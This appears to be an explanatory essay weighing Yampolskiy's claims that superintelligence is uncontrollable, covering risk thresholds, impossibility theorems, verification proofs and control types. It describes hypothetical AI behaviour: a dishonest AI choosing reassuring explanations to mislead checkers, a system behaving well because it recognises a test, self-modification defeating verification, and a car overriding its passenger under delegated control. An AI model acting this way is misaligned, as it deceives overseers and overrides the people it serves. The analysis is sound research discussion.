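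The comparison with locks and fences assumes that the AI is trying to get out. *AI safety mindset*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes the design problem as configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it isn't adversarial. If developers managed that, the strength of the fence would matter much less. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker agree that nobody should want a contest with a superintelligence, but they fear people may have no choice.

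Other dangerous industries do not aim for zero risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners allows a potentially catastrophic system failure if its average probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. A superintelligence that ran for a century at that rate would have about a 0.09% chance of catastrophic failure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that one can hear a 10% chance of disaster cited inside AI labs, a risk almost nobody would accept from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. An acceptable limit could lie between 10% and zero, and people might well want it to be stricter than aviation's, since a superintelligence's failure could kill everyone. Showing that a superintelligence met the limit would be harder than setting one, because aircraft engineers can point to tested parts and decades of flights, and nobody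 has similar evidence for a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy's "Safe Human Problem" is another reason to doubt that safety has to be perfect. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker propose reducing AGI safety to the problem of making one particular human safe. They observe that laws, religion, education, punishment and love have never produced a reliably safe person. They write that the best anyone can hope for is to keep people's unsafe tendencies at a level society can survive.

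Reducing AGI safety to human safety runs in the wrong direction for an impossibility argument. In computer science, reducing problem X to problem Y means that a solution to Y would also solve X. If AGI safety reduces to human safety, then a method for making humans safe would make AGI safe too. The lack of such a method rules out only one way of making AGI safe. Proving that AGI safety is at least as hard as human safety would require reducing human safety to AGI safety, and the paper omits the formal details. The two problems also differ in an important way. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI*, point out that the designers of an AGI get to decide its goals.

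Societies survive despite having unsafe people and unsafe computers. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko remarked in 2010 that a visiting Martian would think computer security was in crisis, and would have thought the same ten years earlier. But people survive one another partly because nobody is stronger than everyone else combined. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's worst examples are dictators, and Yampolskiy told Fridman that dictators have at least always died, but a dictatorship with advanced AI could be permanent. The comparison with humans is therefore reassuring only if power stays spread out.

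Yampolskiy responds to arguments about tolerable risk by saying that success is binary: "either you have a safe and controlled superintelligence or you don't." But a binary outcome can still have any probability. A parachute either opens or it doesn't, and it still matters whether it fails once in a hundred jumps or once in a hundred thousand. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker effectively grant this when they write that "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system". The probability of failure therefore matters, and the Fundamental Thesis of Security does not specify it.

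The one-chance premise is more persuasive than the thesis, and even people who don't think failure is certain take the premise seriously. Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's prospects if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, has said publicly that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", Axios reports.

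Fridman objected that AI improves gradually, so the failures of weaker systems should give warning. Yampolskiy answered that developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and that a model might become dangerous partway through a training run. Tests can catch a system that lies, but they can't rule out that a system is behaving well because it recognises the test. His answer is strongest if capabilities arrive in large jumps.

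### The disagreement with Yann LeCun

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, expects neither large jumps nor unrecoverable failures. According to Axios, he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his reasoning with Yampolskiy's, using the two men's separate appearances on Fridman's podcast.

Language models extracted the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes. Two models worked independently on each task and a third merged their results. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and added premises the speaker had left unstated. They then looked for points where two arguments were incompatible, and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear once the root ones were settled. Two human reviewers checked 200 of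 the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

In this reconstruction, Yampolskiy starts from the perpetual motion comparison. He adds that AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, that existential failures allow no second chance, and that formal verification never reaches 100%. The models added a premise he left unstated, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AIs, as spam filters block junk mail.

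Koçak and colleagues found three root disagreements between the two men:

- **A forecast:** will capabilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
- **A causal claim:** could many good AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **A factual claim:** does the history of countermeasures apply to failures that nobody can recover from?

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so they don't disagree about values. Value judgements also made up only 11% of root disagreements across the podcast's opposing arguments about existential risk, compared with 40% for causal claims and 26% for forecasts.

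The study doesn't judge who is right, and some of its labels are debatable. It classes as a fact Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance with existential risks. That is true of extinction by definition, but the claim that a superintelligence's first serious failure would cause extinction is a forecast. The study also reconstructs his conclusion partly as the claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which LeCun could accept while still thinking the risk manageable. LeCun's appeal to history is also incomplete, because every countermeasure he can point to came from people who had survived the earlier failures.

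## Do the impossibility arguments show that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Past security failures cannot establish claim C, that nobody can control a superintelligence, so Yampolskiy also relies on impossibility results. These are proofs that no method can meet a stated set of requirements. He argues that nobody can fully predict, explain or verify an advanced AI, and then that nobody can control one.

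### Prediction, explanation and verification

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently". He argues that a person who could predict every decision a superintelligence would make could also make those decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

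The proof concerns only predicting an AI's actions "precisely and consistently". Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb concede in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) that it does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough. For example, an amateur playing a top chess engine can't foresee its moves but can foresee that it will win. The amateur can also be sure that it will never move a bishop like a knight, because its programmers let it choose only among legal moves. Safety depends more on predictions like these than on knowing each move in advance. The example is only partly reassuring, though, because the amateur can foresee the result only when the engine's goal is known.

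Yampolskiy argues that the only completely accurate explanation of an AI's decision is the whole computation behind it, which would be too complex for anyone to follow, and that any explanation simple enough to follow has to leave something out. This is probably true, but an incomplete explanation is dangerous only if the missing part matters. People's explanations are incomplete too. A surgeon who explains why she wants to operate leaves out nearly everything that happened in her brain, and patients can still decide sensibly.

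Brcic and Yampolskiy add a more worrying version, in which a dishonest AI could choose the most reassuring of the many simplified explanations that fit the same decision. The better it understood the person checking its work, the more it could mislead them. They only sketch a proof, and they assume that the AI is already dishonest. Still, the argument is a good reason not to rely on an AI's own explanations to test its honesty.

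In his 2016 paper *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy argues that verification leads to an infinite regress. Anyone who accepts a proof that a system meets its specification has to trust the person or program that checked the proof, and that checker must be checked in turn, without end. Verification therefore never gives complete certainty. But the doubt can shrink at each step, because a checker can be much simpler than the thing it checks. If a program of a few thousand lines checks a million-line proof, people need to trust only the program.

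### Four ways to control a car

In his paper on controllability, Yampolskiy considers what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons correctly that anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones. But showing that nobody can control it would not show that nobody can control simpler systems. He leaves the easier cases to future work and accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. However, he expects that technological progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case.

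He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
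- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym because it believes a workout would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox that resembles "This sentence is false". Suppose someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it isn't following the order either. He concludes that the AI is out of control in both cases.

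The paradox shows that no agent can obey every possible order, but it doesn't show that this makes an agent dangerous. A car given the order "Disobey!" can stay parked and display an error message. Armies function even though no soldier can obey that order either. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept much of this. They describe the proof's conditions as "degenerate" and point out that the proof applies equally to control over humans, and even to a person's control over themselves. Yampolskiy has better reasons to reject explicit control, since literal obedience can be dangerous and some users will give malicious orders.

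Yampolskiy objects to delegated control because the AI makes the decisions. His main example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy replies that people who had changed that much would no longer be us, so the AI would serve different people whose wishes might conflict with ours. He thinks they would probably come to value something unsafe, such as antinatalism (the view that it is wrong to have children), and that humanity would then die out.

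People who hand over every decision are, almost by definition, no longer in control. The argument that they would be unsafe is weaker. Yampolskiy claims that a superintelligent adviser would have different values from ours, because otherwise it wouldn't be very useful. But an adviser who shares our values can be useful by knowing more. A good accountant shares a client's wish to pay no more tax than necessary, and knows better how to achieve it. Yampolskiy also gives no evidence for his prediction about antinatalism.

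Yampolskiy gives implicit and aligned control much less attention. He calls them intermediates that trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either", and he offers no separate proof about them. Yet most practical proposals fall in this range, because developers generally want an AI that follows instructions with common sense, refuses some of them and lets people correct it. Yampolskiy allows that a system between the extremes could "be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

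He has one further argument that would cover every type. If malicious people can control an AI, it is unsafe, and if they can't, everyone else has lost control of it too. This treats control as all or nothing. A self-driving car could refuse every order to drive into a crowd and still let its owner choose where to go.

Yampolskiy's claimed proof is therefore quite narrow. He writes that, for all four types, people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", which is compatible with having both with 99.99% certainty.

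In a comment on the LessWrong summary by von Wendt and Ellen, one reader objected that Yampolskiy had discussed two extremes poorly and dismissed everything between them. The commenter wanted him to weaken his claims to match the support he gave. Linda Linsefors, whose feedback appears in another comment, thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

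Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about "every possible mind design", including human minds, some of which are nice, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also observes that people say "impossible" when they have a mathematical proof, but also when they mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is aiming for proof, but he has one only for explicit control, under odd conditions. For implicit and aligned control, he shows only that he can't see a way to achieve them.

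Yampolskiy again answers that the burden of proof lies with those who claim that superintelligence can be controlled. He adds that they should ideally supply a constructive proof, which would show how to build a controlled superintelligence and not merely that one could exist.

### Borrowed theorems

Yampolskiy also argues that solving the control problem would require solving smaller problems that researchers in other fields have proved unsolvable. The argument works only if control does require solving them.

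One of Yampolskiy's examples is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired state. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence, because they can't model one. But the theorem is about optimal regulators, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal. A simple thermostat contains no model of the weather or of people opening windows. It lets the temperature drift by a degree or two, but the house stays comfortable. A superintelligence would be harder to control than a house's temperature if it tried to outwit people, which is a real reason to worry but doesn't follow from the theorem.

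Rice's theorem is more relevant. Take any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never harming a human. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has that property. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove the case of harm directly:

1. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program will harm people.
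2. Take any program T. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, harms people.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise does not.
4. The algorithm could therefore tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the harm-detecting algorithm can't exist.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their paper's title. They define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise. A stricter system that blocks every program it can't verify as safe would not count as containment, though it could protect people.

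Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish, but a program that counts to ten and then stops clearly will. Developers don't have to judge all possible programs, because they can choose to build only those they can prove safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious practical objection, but not a mathematical proof. They also concede that a checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate, and note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war.

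*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) develops the idea of building only systems that can be proved aligned. Engineers would start with a few components and operations already proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. This method gives infinitely many aligned systems, and nobody has to determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

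Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length, a checker can in principle try every input. But an input of 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They therefore suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default.

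The check depends on a "judge function" that can tell whether an output is aligned. Melo and colleagues assume that this function already exists, though they acknowledge that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. They also acknowledge that checking a language model's individual replies guarantees nothing about an agent that calls the model repeatedly, so they want to limit the running time of the whole agent. Such a limit would make the agent less capable. They have therefore shown a way around Rice's theorem, but not how to build a safe superintelligence.

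Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023, covers impossibility results from many fields. The 2021 preprint lists more than forty and marks which ones have proofs. It marks unexplainability as unproven and the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that a 100% guarantee of safety is impossible but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and they call for more research on whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible. Their conclusion is much weaker than the one in Yampolskiy's 2024 book.

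### New proofs in 2026

Three papers from 2026 offer further proofs about the limits of verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives Yampolskiy the least support. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Hasan shows that if a verifier never proves anything false, then above some level of complexity it can't prove that a record of AI behaviour both complies with a policy and exceeds that level. If it could, a short program could search for the proof and print the record, so the record wouldn't be complex.

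Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because the obstacle is proving that a record of behaviour is complex, and a verifier doesn't need to prove that to certify compliance. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the record contains a million random speeds below 50. A program can certify the record by checking each speed, without knowing how random the speeds are.

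Pérez-Acle (2026) has a stronger result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which may run. One requirement is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe. He proves that if a machine must be able to check every certificate in finite time, no set of rules can certify all the safe programs and only those. For example, a program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

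The proof assumes that programs may run forever. With a time limit, a gatekeeper can check every program, but one that is always right must sometimes take nearly the whole limit to check a single program. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs to measure how often the problem arises, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none.

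The hard cases are therefore rare among random programs. They still matter for Yampolskiy's argument, because a hostile superintelligence could write them on purpose. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but a gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't clear, including some harmless programs, remains safe even against these cases. Pérez-Acle notes that software for checking additions to an operating system's core already works this way.

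*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) comes closest to Yampolskiy's worst case. Gumbau Mezquita sets out to make Yampolskiy's informal idea of unverifiability precise, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. He also replies to Melo and colleagues that even if each machine is finite and always stops, no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines, and a self-modifying system might turn into any of them.

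This strengthens Yampolskiy's case against certifying a system that can rewrite itself without restriction. But the proof assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would then lose some of its ability to improve. He also writes that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

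### Can a simple checker supervise a superintelligence?

Gumbau Mezquita also develops Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers. He argues that a supervisor weaker than an AGI would have blind spots, and that one strong enough to have none would itself be an AGI that needed supervision.

Mathematics offers a partial counterexample. AI systems can write mathematical proofs that a program called Lean can check. Lean could not have found these proofs, but it checks every step, so unless it has a bug, greater intelligence doesn't help an AI get a false proof accepted. Developers could likewise require an AI to prove that an action is safe before taking it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the AI would then have to forgo safe actions whose proofs were too complex.

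A bigger obstacle is that nobody has a formal specification of "safe". Mathematicians can state Goldbach's conjecture exactly, so Lean could check a proof of it. The work on AI safety leaves this step out. Melo and colleagues take their judge function as given, and Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden operation is "not a model of harm". Engineers can prove that a program never opens a particular file, but they can't yet formally state what it would mean for the program's advice never to cause a disaster. A specification would also have to describe the physical world, and Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that nobody knows the world's axioms.

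Because the specification is missing, nobody can prove either that a particular superintelligence would be safe or that every possible one would be unsafe.
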